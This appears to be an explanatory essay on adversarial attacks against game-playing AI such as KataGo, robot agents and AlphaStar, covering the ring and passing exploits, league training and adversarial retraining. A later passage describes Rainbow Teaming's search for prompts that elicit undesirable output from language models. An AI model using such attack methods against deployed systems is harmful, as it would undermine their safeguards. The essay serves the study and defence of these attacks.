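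In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A group's liberties are the empty points next to it, and a player captures the group by filling the last one. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search then explores possible continuations, examining roughly one position per "visit", and more visits make KataGo stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player without search, and that above about 128 visits per move it plays better than any human.

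The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. The robot attackers had less access, since they saw only their victims' actions. But anyone who can run a copy of KataGo has the same access as this attacker, and the program is free to download.

An ordinary Go program searches as if its opponent would choose moves the way it does, so its plans rarely depend on the opponent blundering. The attacker searched its own moves in the usual way, but on KataGo's turns it sampled a move from KataGo's network. It could therefore predict KataGo's mistakes and choose a line of play that would be terrible against anyone else.

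This shortcut predicts KataGo well only when KataGo isn't searching. Wang and colleagues also tried running the victim's full search at each of its turns, which is accurate but multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. An attacker that uses 600 visits and simulates only 100 victim visits would add about 60,000 visits to every move. They mostly used the shortcut, which worked well enough.

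The attacker's network began with random weights and had 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40. It would have lost every game against the finished program and learned very little, so it first played old versions from KataGo's public training history. Once it was winning more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger version. Later stages also increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move. The attacker trained only on its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

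The amount of training compute matters because an attacker trained with a lot of it might simply be a better Go player. KataGo's training used the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU. The first successful attacker used 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% as much. The second used 2,223, or 14%, and a version from about halfway through its training already won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

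### Winning by passing

A game of Go ends when both players pass consecutively. The first attacker claimed one corner, let KataGo surround the rest of the board and scattered weak stones there. KataGo then passed too early, and the attacker passed as well and won on points. Against KataGo without search, this worked in 99.9% of games.

The result depended on the Tromp-Taylor scoring rules, which are standard in computer Go. When people finish a game, they agree on which stones are "dead", meaning certain to be captured, and take them off the board. Tromp-Taylor scoring leaves them on. The attacker scored its corner, which contained no enemy stones, while its dead stones kept KataGo from scoring the much larger area that KataGo had surrounded.

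Many Go players thought this was a technicality, because to a human eye KataGo had won these games easily. Even the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, says that KataGo's confidence was "in a way" right, since capturing most of the stray stones would have been simple. Some people suspected that KataGo had learned, or had been set up, to stop playing once a game was decided, as polite humans do.

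Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules they had configured it to use. Its network receives the rules as part of its input and was trained on this rule set at least as often as any other. The researchers had turned off KataGo's optional features that encourage human-like passing. KataGo also wasn't deliberately giving up points it didn't need. On average across a sample of 250 games, it predicted after its last move that it would win by 135 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

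The critics have some support, because the version of Tromp-Taylor that KataGo mostly trained on removes some dead stones, though only where they provably cannot survive. In the LessWrong discussion of *Adversarial policies beat professional-level Go AIs*, a commenter who had flatly denied that KataGo learned under human rules later conceded that this version is "definitely more human-like than raw Tromp-Taylor". KataGo may have learned to rely on the scoring to remove dead stones, even where the rules did not do so. Wang and colleagues instead guess that the attacker's games were very unlike anything KataGo had seen in self-play.

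The researchers are right that KataGo made a real error under the rules in force. The attack is also a clear implementation exploit, since a player of the same strength that passed at the right time would win easily. But the critics are right that it reveals very little about how well KataGo fights for territory. The attack was also fragile. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the attacker's win rate fell to 15%, or to 88% if the attacker simulated KataGo's search exactly. At 32 visits, the attack no longer worked.

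### The ring that KataGo does not defend

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had any legal move outside its own secure territory. The patched version was nearly as strong as the original and won all 1,000 games against the passing attacker.

The patch introduced a new fault by often preventing the program from passing. Go has positions called seki, in which whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave them alone. When the patched program couldn't pass, it had to ruin its own position. In a side experiment, an attacker that started from an early KataGo network learned to set up these positions repeatedly. It consistently beat the patched program but lost to the original, which makes it perhaps the purest implementation exploit in the study.

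The main attacker started from random weights and found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large group of stones that joined up in a ring, then gradually surrounded the ring, which KataGo failed to defend. In one game that a Go expert analysed, KataGo could have saved the group with moves that a player with a few months' experience might well have found. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the group.

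The scoring dispute does not affect this attack. The attacker really does take the stones off the board, which would swing the score under any rules that people use, and KataGo does not have to pass early for it to work. The attack was successful with and without the patch. These are the results against the unpatched program, with the attacker always using 600 visits per move:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
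|---:|---:|---:|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits KataGo is already far better than any human, and searching 10 million visits takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. Search clearly helps, but the last two rows are too uncertain to show how much. They differ by ten points, but with only 50 games in each row, the standard error of that difference is about eight. The largest search also ran in 1,024 parallel threads, which makes each visit somewhat less useful.

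Whichever side lost usually lost by a huge margin. In the sample games on *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's page about the cyclic attack, the attacker beats the 10-million-visit KataGo by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and loses twice, by 127.5 and 282.5. The attacker gives away most of the board to build the ring, so it has almost nothing if the capture fails.

Wang and colleagues also tested how much search KataGo would have needed to avoid its decisive mistakes. They took ten games that it had lost while using 1,600 visits and returned to the last position from which it could have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo preferred a winning move in eight of the ten. But the attacker had also trained against victims that searched more, and had learned to set deeper traps. The decisive mistake came about six moves before the capture against weaker search, and about eight moves before it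 against 10 million visits. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

Nobody has fully explained the mistake. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts a group's liberties by passing information along its stones. On a ring, the information may keep going round, so the network counts the same liberties several times and rates the group as very safe. Some evidence supports a problem of this kind. The researchers took positions with a ring and broke it by changing one stone or two neighbouring stones, which barely affected the state of the game. Many versions of KataGo then evaluated the position completely differently. The biggest differences inside the network were in a few channels of its 26th layer, though the cause may be in an earlier layer.

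### Amateurs, experts and other programs

A novice can beat the attackers that beat KataGo. *Human games*, another page on the project's website, has the records. Tony Wang, a member of the team who was new to Go, beat the cyclic attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the passing attacker by more than 250 points in both games. The team also put the cyclic attacker on KGS, an online Go server, for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade.

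These games were slightly unfair to the attacker, because its search assumed that its human opponents would play like KataGo. The team doubts that the attacker would have won with better predictions, because its attacks worked poorly even against other versions of KataGo.

A strong human player can also carry out the ring attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, each using 100,000 visits per move. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat that bot after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a top professional would expect to beat anyone. Other players have since used the method against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

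The trained attacker itself transferred much less well. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. That is poor compared with its record against KataGo, but a beginner would normally expect to win none, since even the best humans almost never beat these programs. Pelrine did far better because he understood the idea and could adjust when a program replied unexpectedly, while the attacker was still planning for KataGo's replies.

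### Exploit or good strategy

The best evidence that the attacker did more than prepare well, as any player might by studying an opponent's weaknesses, is that it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but loses to novices. Circular results like these are normal in rock-paper-scissors and don't imply that anyone's program is faulty. In Go, however, strong players beat weak ones very reliably, so an attacker that won through skill would not lose to a beginner.

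The attacker's training history also suggests that it wins by exploiting its opponent rather than by playing better. As its attack on strong versions of KataGo improved, its win rate against an early, weak version fell. The expert who reviewed the games thinks the weak version didn't see the trap either, but played a lot of unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save it.

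The substitution test is harder to apply when an attack also works against other programs. The test needs an equally strong opponent without the fault, and when Wang and colleagues published their results, it wasn't clear that one existed. If every top program mishandles rings, surrounding rings is a very good way to win a computer Go tournament. The transfer suggests a fault common to a whole way of building Go programs, one that several teams reproduced independently. It is still a fault, because people who play far worse than these programs can see the danger.

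The programs mostly combine tree search with a convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and they learn from self-play. Wu blames the network. Another possibility is that rings are so rare in normal games that the programs get almost no practice with them in self-play. Retrained and redesigned versions of KataGo test these explanations better than the original attacks do. Timbers and colleagues separately beat a private copy of the Go program AlphaZero in 65% of games when it used 800 visits per move, so KataGo isn't the only vulnerable program.

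Keeping a program private may not protect it if it shares a weakness with a freely available one. Someone could find the weakness in the free program and then use it on the private one, which they had never been able to study. Pelrine did more or less this to the KGS bot.

Some people took the human wins as a reason to stop calling these programs superhuman, as in the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Whether the label fits depends on what "superhuman" should mean. KataGo will beat any human who plays normal Go, but it may lose to someone who knows about the rings, and a description of its average strength doesn't include that weakness.

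### Rewards written by a language model

The robot attackers learned only from whether they had won. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write more detailed reward formulas for each contest. They trained attackers briefly on each candidate formula, and GPT-4o compared the results and used the best formula to guide its next attempt. This took four rounds and 32 calls to the model. A second component identified the moments when a bad action would harm the victim most, and rewarded the attacker for disrupting the victim at those moments.

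In You Shall Not Pass, an attacker trained with the language model's rewards won 80% of the time, or 85% with the second component added. Jiang and colleagues report 51% for the original method, which rewarded only wins. They found similar improvements in the humanoid sumo and penalty contests and in three driving simulations, where success rates rose from around 30% to between 54% and 60%.

These gains may be smaller than they look. Gleave and colleagues' original attacker had won 86% of games in You Shall Not Pass, so the new attacker roughly matched the published result and beat only a weak reproduction of it. The two studies may have used different victims or amounts of training, so their results can't be compared exactly.

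It is also unclear whether all these attackers were exploiting weaknesses in their victims. The sumo formula rewards standing upright, moving steadily and controlling the ring, which are all part of good sumo, so an attacker trained on it might win by wrestling better. Hiding the attacker from the victim, as in the earlier robot experiment, would help show which explanation is right. The clearest benefit of using a language model is convenience, because an expert usually needs several attempts to write a useful reward formula by hand.

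### Attackers that are not playing

An attacker can be a bystander rather than the victim's opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders to attack victims in StarCraft II battles and driving simulations. These attackers had no role in the victim's task and saw only some of what was happening. They could not see the victim's rewards, so they learned from signs that it was failing, such as damage to its units or delays in its task.

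On four StarCraft maps, the victims won 95% to 100% of the time when left alone, but only 0% to 10% with hostile bystanders present. Success in a highway simulation fell from 100% to 12%, and at an intersection it fell from 72% to 28%. Peng and colleagues write that every win rate fell to 10% or less, but both of their driving success rates stayed above that. Using more attackers generally made the attack stronger.

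These effects are large, and they matter for any system that has to work among strangers. But they don't show that the attackers made the victims' networks malfunction. Gleave and colleagues avoided driving because one side's gain isn't necessarily the other's loss, so even a perfect driver may do badly among hostile ones. At the intersection, three attacking cars surrounded one victim, and a careful human might not have got through either. Hiding the attackers from the victim would be a poor test for a malfunction, because a driver who can't see the other cars is likely to crash anyway.

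## League training and other attempts to remove the weaknesses

KataGo had played millions of games against itself before anyone trained an attacker against it, but it still hadn't learned to defend a ring of stones. Copies of a program tend to misjudge the same positions. If both copies evaluate a ring as safe, its owner doesn't defend it and the opponent doesn't try to capture it. The game ends without exposing the mistake, so training doesn't correct it.

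KataGo's developer, David Wu, writes in the online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about attempts to defend the program, that rings are also rare in self-play. He adds that the network learns too little about them from ordinary fights between groups of stones. By mid-2026 KataGo's main training run had produced about 95 million games. If one kind of ring fight came up once in a million games, the run would contain only about 95 examples of it.

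### A champion, an amateur and an attacker

The exploitability of a strategy σ is

exploitability(σ) = max u(π, σ) − v,

where the maximum is over every strategy π that an opponent could use, u is the opponent's payoff, and v is what the opponent would get in equilibrium. In a game that treats both players alike, v is zero. In Go, nobody can calculate exploitability exactly, and a trained attacker's results give only a lower bound. If wins count +1 and losses −1, an attacker that wins 97% of its games shows that its victim's exploitability is at least 0.94, where the maximum is 1.

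Suppose that a champion beats an amateur 90% of the time, the amateur beats an attacker 95% of the time, and the attacker beats the champion 97% of the time. The numbers are invented, but the original attackers on KataGo also beat the program and lost to amateurs. Scoring each pairing as wins minus losses gives this table:

| | Against champion | Against amateur | Against attacker | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
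| Champion | – | +0.80 | −0.94 | −0.07 |
| Amateur | −0.80 | – | +0.90 | +0.05 |
| Attacker | +0.94 | −0.90 | – | +0.02 |

In equilibrium, a player picks among the three at random, with odds that leave an opponent nothing to gain from any choice. Let c, a and x be the shares of champion, amateur and attacker. An opponent who sends the champion then scores 0.80a − 0.94x, which must be zero, and the other two rows give similar equations. The solution is

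c : a : x = 0.90 : 0.94 : 0.80,

or about 34% champion, 36% amateur and 30% attacker. Each player's share depends on the match between the other two. The champion's share would rise if the amateur beat the attacker more often, because the attacker would then be a riskier choice.

One rating per player cannot represent these results. The Elo system predicts results from the differences between ratings, which means it multiplies the odds along a chain of pairings. The first two pairings have win rates of 90% and 95%, or odds of 9 to 1 and 19 to 1. From these, Elo would predict that the champion beats the attacker with odds of 171 to 1, or 99.4% of the time, but the champion actually wins 3% of the time. Fitting Elo to all three pairings instead gives the players almost equal ratings, which hides how one-sided every match is.

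Among these three, the champion is the easiest to exploit, at 0.94, and the amateur is the hardest, at 0.80. The champion is still the better entrant in most tournaments, because in a field of amateurs and attackers it outscores the amateur until attackers make up 30% of the field. Exploitability measures how badly a program does against an opponent that has studied it, so it matters much more for a program that anyone can download and practise against.

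### Adding one best response at a time

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) proposed policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method for training against a whole population. PSRO keeps a pool of policies for each player, beginning with one that acts at random. It plays the pooled policies against each other and records the average results in a table like the one above. From the table it calculates a mix of policies for each player, for example the equilibrium mix. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy against opponents drawn from the other side's mix. Those opponents don't change during training, so this is the same one-agent problem that an attacker solves against a fixed victim. The new policy joins the pool, PSRO fills in the missing results, and the process repeats.

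Suppose the pool starts with only the champion. The best response is the attacker, which joins the pool. Since the attacker beats the champion, the equilibrium of this two-policy pool is to send the attacker every time, and the best response to that is the amateur. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is the mix calculated above. None of the three can gain against it, so the process stops. A method that responded only to the newest policy would cycle endlessly from champion to attacker to amateur and back to champion.

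An older algorithm, double oracle, does this with exact best responses and always reaches an equilibrium in two-player games, though it may have to add every possible strategy first. PSRO's best responses are approximate because a neural network learns them. If the network never discovers the ring attack, the attacker never enters the pool, and the champion looks unbeatable in the table.

Lanctot and colleagues were concerned that policies trained only against an equilibrium mix would be unprepared for other opponents, so they gave every policy in the pool at least a small chance of being picked as an opponent. They also built a faster version of their method that trains a fixed number of policies in parallel, using slightly outdated copies of the others.

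In their experiments with a game of laser tag, they trained pairs of agents together several times, changing only the random seed, and then matched agents from different runs. After ordinary joint training, agents on three maps earned 34%, 63% and 72% less reward with a new partner than with the one they had trained with. After training with the parallel version of PSRO, they earned 6%, 8% and 15% less. Much of what the agents learned in ordinary training was evidently how to deal with one particular partner. Ordinary training caused almost no loss in a game about collecting apples, where agents had little need to react to each other.

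The results in Leduc hold'em, the six-card poker game, were more mixed. PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first than that of a rival method that responds to the average of past play, but then it levelled off, and the rival ended up less exploitable. PSRO's policies still won more than the rival's against a set of fixed bots. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that PSRO may give up some closeness to equilibrium to adapt to a range of opponents.

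New versions of PSRO still appear, including *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026). *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to generate the policies.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind used a related method, league training, for AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II. In this strategy game, two players gather resources, build armies and fight, and each sees only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) explains why self-play struggles to find new strategies in StarCraft. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will use aircraft badly at first and lose, so training steers it away from aircraft before it can learn to use them.

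AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, and later training penalised it for departing from what it had learned. In a reduced version of the experiment, the agent's rating was 1,540 with human data and 149 without it.

StarCraft has three playable races, and for each one the league trained a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters. The main agents were meant to play the real games, while the exploiters were there to find weaknesses. Each agent periodically added a frozen copy of itself to the league, which grew to almost 900 players over 44 days.

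| Agent | Trains against | Adds a copy to the league | Goes back to imitating humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), past main exploiters and main players it can no longer beat (15%) | At regular intervals | Never |
| Main exploiter | Main agents | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or at a time limit | Every time it adds a copy |
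| League exploiter | All past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or at a time limit | 25% of the times it adds a copy |

Most games against past players would be a waste of time, because the agent already beats nearly all of them. The league therefore favours hard opponents. If the agent beats an opponent with probability x, the chance of drawing that opponent is proportional to

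(1 − x)ᵖ,

where p controls how strongly the league concentrates on the hardest ones. Suppose p is 2 and an agent has three possible opponents, which it beats 95%, 50% and 10% of the time. The weights are 0.0025, 0.25 and 0.81, so it plays the hardest opponent in 76% of its games and the easiest in about one game in 400. An agent that trained against all three equally could ignore a single opponent with a strange but effective attack and still have a good average. Under this rule it keeps meeting that opponent until it learns to win.

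Under this rule, a new main exploiter loses almost every game and learns little. If its win rate is under 20%, it may practise against older versions of the main agents. Each version is chosen with weight x(1 − x), where x is the exploiter's win rate against that version, so the weight is highest for versions the exploiter beats half the time.

### Which parts of the league helped

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in a smaller setting, with one map and one race. Main agents trained without exploiters reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. They also had whole leagues play each other, each using its equilibrium mix of players. The three leagues scored 6%, 35% and 62% on this measure, which is closer to exploitability. The exploiters helped much more by this measure than by rating.

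Another test compared ways of choosing training opponents. Pure self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 from a mix of self-play and hard past opponents. But its lowest win rate against any of its past versions averaged only 46%, compared with around 70% for the methods that kept playing past versions. A developer who looked only at ratings would have had little reason to prefer the mix. Playing all past versions equally often also avoided this weakness, but reached a rating of only 1,143. Warriors in Core War also fell into fewer cycles when they trained against more of their predecessors.

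In the full league, the researchers counted about 3 million cycles in which one player usually beat a second, the second usually beat a third and the third usually beat the first. Only about 200 of these cycles consisted entirely of main agents. The exploiters had found many specialised ways to win, while newer main agents consistently beat both older main agents and the exploiters. The exploiters also won less often as training went on.

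This is good evidence that league training makes agents more robust, but mainly against the kinds of attack the league contained. The researchers also tested the main agents against 17 strategies the league had not trained on, and the results improved steadily. But they picked those strategies by hand from human play and did not train a new attacker against the finished agent. In online games, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players, but it played under anonymous accounts, and each version played only 30 to 60 games per race. Vinyals and colleagues state that these games do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play.

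### What exploiters find and what they miss

An exploiter can discover an attack that nobody on the development team has imagined, which is a large advantage over a fixed list of test opponents. It is rewarded directly for finding the main agent's weaknesses, and the main agent then has to fix them to keep winning. In AlphaStar, exploiters used three quarters of the training computation, because they made up nine of the 12 agents and every agent trained on the same amount of hardware for the same time.

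The same reward also encourages attacks that work only against one agent in the league. A main exploiter scores just as well by triggering an oddity in the main agent's network as by finding a strategy that would trouble a good human player. This is useful practice for the main agent, which needs to fix such oddities. But once a copy of the exploiter joins the league, other agents train against it and may learn to exploit its oddities. The rule that favours hard opponents increases the time they spend on this. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that exploiters' strategies may not be robust, which is one reason to judge the league by its main agents.

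League training has a harder time removing faults in software that all the agents share. If a strange sequence of orders made every agent's program freeze, an exploiter that found it would win all its games. The main agents could not fix the bug through training, because it would be in the code that runs them, so they could only learn to use it first. Vinyals and colleagues report no such case, but a league that counted a freeze as a loss would reward agents for making their opponents freeze.

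AlphaStar's exploiters may also have missed some weaknesses because they played too much like humans. They started as imitations of human players, were regularly reset to that starting point, and were penalized for straying from it. This probably helped them find attacks that people would use, but made it harder to find strategies like that of the robot that won by lying on the ground. Later work suggests that they did miss some weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gave exploiters specific goals and found that they were much better than AlphaStar's at spotting weaknesses in both the main agent and the whole league.

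### Hand-written positions in KataGo's training

No comparable league exists for Go, where developers have tried defences that need less computation. Wu knew of the ring weakness before anyone trained an attacker to use it. In a forum thread called *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he recalls that when the weakness came to light, in about 2020 or 2021, he tested several other Go programs and found that they shared it.

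In December 2022, after the attack, Wu began starting some of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions that contained rings. This is a form of adversarial training, which adds known attacks to an agent's training so that it learns to withstand them. At first, only 0.08% of games started from these positions. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other versions of the ring and Wu added them.

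The retrained KataGo defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested whether new attackers could beat it. They included several members of the team behind the original attacks, and gave each attacker the same access to KataGo as before. These are the results for successive versions of KataGo:

| KataGo version | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
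|---|---|---:|---:|
| May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

Each ring attacker began as a copy of an earlier one and trained further against the new KataGo. Wu added positions from the December 2023 attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, but the researchers still found a ring attack that won most of its games against the May version. The attacks became less reliable, however. The original attacker had won 97% of its games against an unprotected KataGo with 4,096 visits, while none of these ring attackers won more than 65% against the new KataGo with the same number of visits. Tseng and colleagues think the training makes attacks more complicated and may reduce the variety of attacks that work.

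The gift attack used Go's "superko" rule instead of rings. The rule forbids a player to recreate an earlier board position. The attacker arranged positions where KataGo needlessly let it capture two stones. KataGo could normally have taken one back, but superko forbade it, so a group of the attacker's stones that should have died survived. Training this attacker took 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

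The mistake is surprising because KataGo's input marks every move that superko forbids. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change when he changed the superko rule. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from normal games, where the shape is reasonably common but harmless and the rule almost never affects the right move. The damage is only two or three moves away, so a modest amount of search finds it, and the attack works poorly when KataGo uses many visits.

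Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had carried out the original ring attack by hand, also learned the new attacks. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes his games against the December 2023 KataGo. His gift attack worked only when KataGo used a single visit, and several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. With one ring attack, he failed more than 20 times before winning at 512 visits. With the larger ring, he won at 4,096 visits after two failures. A human could therefore still exploit the weakness after retraining, though by then it took an expert who had studied the attackers' games.

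### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Hand-written positions cover only the attacks that people already know about. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained KataGo against the latest attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself to keep its general skill. The 18% share was far larger than the fraction of a percent devoted to attacks in the official training.

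KataGo learned each defence quickly. With at least 16 visits, each version usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. The final version lost a few percent of its games to attackers it had trained against. But the last attacker, which had trained against that final version, still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Training this attacker through all the rounds took 26% as much compute as training the defended KataGo.

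The researchers also ran a more demanding test, using a new attacker that had taken no part in the nine rounds. They started it from an early version of their original attacker, which did not yet use rings, and gave it access only to the final KataGo. It found a ring attack anyway and won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the compute used to train KataGo. At low search levels, the final KataGo was about as easy to beat as an unprotected one. Within 500 GPU-days, the attacker was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the original KataGo.

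The defence held up much better when KataGo searched more. At 4,096 visits, the new attacker won only 4% of games and further training stopped helping. Another new attacker, which used a different ring, also failed at high visit counts. The original attack had carried over quickly from low search to high, but these did not. Repeated retraining had therefore removed an important part of the weakness, though the last attacker from the nine rounds shows that some of it remained.

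The attacks in the different rounds look very similar to a human. They differ mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. A person who understands one attack can defend against the others fairly easily, but KataGo had to learn to defend against each more or less separately.

### Replacing the convolutional network

Wu suspected that KataGo's convolutional network caused the ring weakness. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained it from scratch by self-play, so it could not have inherited the weakness from a convolutional program's games. It played at about the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

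The original attacker, with no further training, beat this program in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After training against it, the attacker won 78% even at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program by hand, using a ring. In the *Beyond the Board* discussion, a commenter who had suspected convolutions conceded that he had apparently been wrong.

This result shows that convolution isn't necessary for the weakness, though a much deeper transformer or another design might still do better. Tseng and colleagues now consider self-play a likely cause, because playing an opponent with identical strength and reasoning does little to push a program to explore. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a hybrid of alternating convolutional and transformer layers that was considerably more robust than a similar convolutional network, although some ring positions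 still fooled it. However, these positions came from the existing attack, and the pure transformer did far worse against an attacker trained specifically against it.

One of the professional games provides some evidence that training on hand-written positions can help. The transformer lost to Ryan Li after making a mistake in a complicated corner opening called the flying dagger. Other Go programs have had trouble with this opening, and KataGo had trained on hand-written positions to fix the problem. The transformer's training did not include those positions, and it seems to have developed the same weakness, according to *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website. It won the rematch, in which Li agreed to avoid the opening. Extra training positions may work much better against a narrow, well-known weakness like this than against rings, which come in many forms.

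On July 29, 2026, the KataGo project released its first official version that supports transformers, describing the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier ones. The main training run was to switch to them once enough volunteers had upgraded. The published attacks by Tseng and colleagues came before these networks, so their win rates don't measure how robust the new ones are. KataGo's official ratings don't measure this either, because they come entirely from games between KataGo networks. The project varies the pairings to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects and warns that the ratings may still be slightly inflated. Even varied pairings would not reveal a weakness that all the networks share and none of them exploits.

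Some networks that people have trained from KataGo show that a network can be strong without being robust. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page describes a small one from September 2025 that its trainer seems to have optimised for beating superhuman opponents. According to the page, it might be fragile and play poorly when it is behind or in unfamiliar situations. The page also says that another privately tuned network might lack some fixes for blind spots, because work on those continued in the main run through 2025.

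### Searching for many attacks at once

An ordinary attacker that has found one winning trick gains little by looking for another, so it is a slow way to collect weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes methods that search for many different weaknesses instead. One of these methods tests TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. The method divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is, and in each cell keeps the situation where TiZero falls furthest short of a reference policy. It then makes small changes to these situations and keeps any new version where TiZero falls even further short. This produces a map of weaknesses across the whole pitch, including cases where TiZero mishandles offside.

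Samvelyan applied the same idea to language models in a method called Rainbow Teaming. An evolutionary search varies prompts and keeps a diverse collection of those that lead a model to produce undesirable output. Developers can then train the model on them. The method has helped test and improve the safety of Llama 3, Meta's family of downloadable models. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) cites work by other researchers who have treated attacks on language models explicitly as a game between populations.

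The Go experiments suggest that such training should be tested by training a new attacker against the finished model, as well as by checking whether the collected prompts still work. KataGo nearly always withstood the attacks it had been trained on, but it failed when a new attacker was trained against the finished version. Language models may also be harder to defend than Go programs, because an attacker can write almost anything, while a Go player has at most a few hundred legal moves. On the other hand, a language model is trained on a great deal of text about deception and misuse, and might generalise from a few examples better than KataGo does from a few rings. The Go results can't show which of these differences matters more.

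### More attacks or the same problem again

Tseng and colleagues think adversarial training might succeed if someone could find new attacks much faster. KataGo could then train on far more of them, and a large enough collection might cover every attack that matters. Defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and over their nine rounds the attackers used 18 times as much compute as the defence. The weak results of new attackers at 4,096 visits are encouraging, since KataGo had trained for only nine rounds against a single line of attackers.

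The sceptical view is that fixing one fault just moves the problem elsewhere. KataGo's record since 2022 looks a lot like this. Each round of fixes was followed by another ring attack, and the gift attack exploited a part of the game that the fixes hadn't covered. Patches can also create new faults, as the rule against early passing did.

The nine rounds provide some evidence against the strong version of this view. Later attackers also beat versions of KataGo earlier than the one they had trained against. If retraining had created the faults they used, those earlier versions should have been immune. It seems more likely that most of these faults were there from the start and each attacker found a different one. This agrees with Wu's explanation that any one attacker settles somewhat arbitrarily on one or two weaknesses and leaves many others undiscovered.

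If the number of faults is fixed, training could in principle remove them all, but there may be an enormous number. Wu lists some of the ways ring fights can differ, such as the size of the ring, the space it encloses, how firmly its stones connect and whether the group inside can survive. Ten yes-or-no features would give 1,024 combinations. Training on them one at a time would be slow, and success depends on KataGo eventually learning what they have in common, as human beginners do after a few examples. The published results so far show very little such generalization. They support more adversarial training as a way to make attacks rarer and harder to develop, but not yet as a way to eliminate them.

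Tseng and colleagues suggest two other approaches. One is to use PSRO or a similar method from the beginning, so that attackers find weaknesses like the ring while the program is still learning. This would take a lot of computation, because the pool might need many attackers that each take as much to train as the original one. The other is to let the program keep changing after release, so that an attacker can no longer practise against a fixed victim. Its developers would then lose the safety of freezing a tested program.

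## Trading programs that exploit other trading programs

Trading programs often run unchanged for months while other traders study how they respond. A tournament organiser who dislikes an exploit can disqualify the bot that used it or change the rules before the next round. In a market, the loser can fix its program and complain to the authorities, but a court may take years to decide whether the winner did anything wrong. Two such disputes ended in acquittals, one in Norway in 2012 and one in New York in November 2026.

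### A pricing robot in Oslo

In late 2007 and early 2008, two Norwegian day traders who did not know each other noticed that the prices of some little-traded Oslo shares moved mechanically. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. The prices came from the brokerage Timber Hill's market-making program, which offered to buy and sell the same shares all day and earned the small difference between its two prices.

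A market maker has good reason to raise its prices when people buy from it, since the buyers may know something it doesn't. A large purchase is usually stronger evidence of this than a small one. But according to the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment (Norges Høyesterett, *HR-2012-00919-A*, 2012), Timber Hill's program moved both its buying and selling prices after a trade however few shares had changed hands, and even if part of its last offer was still unsold.

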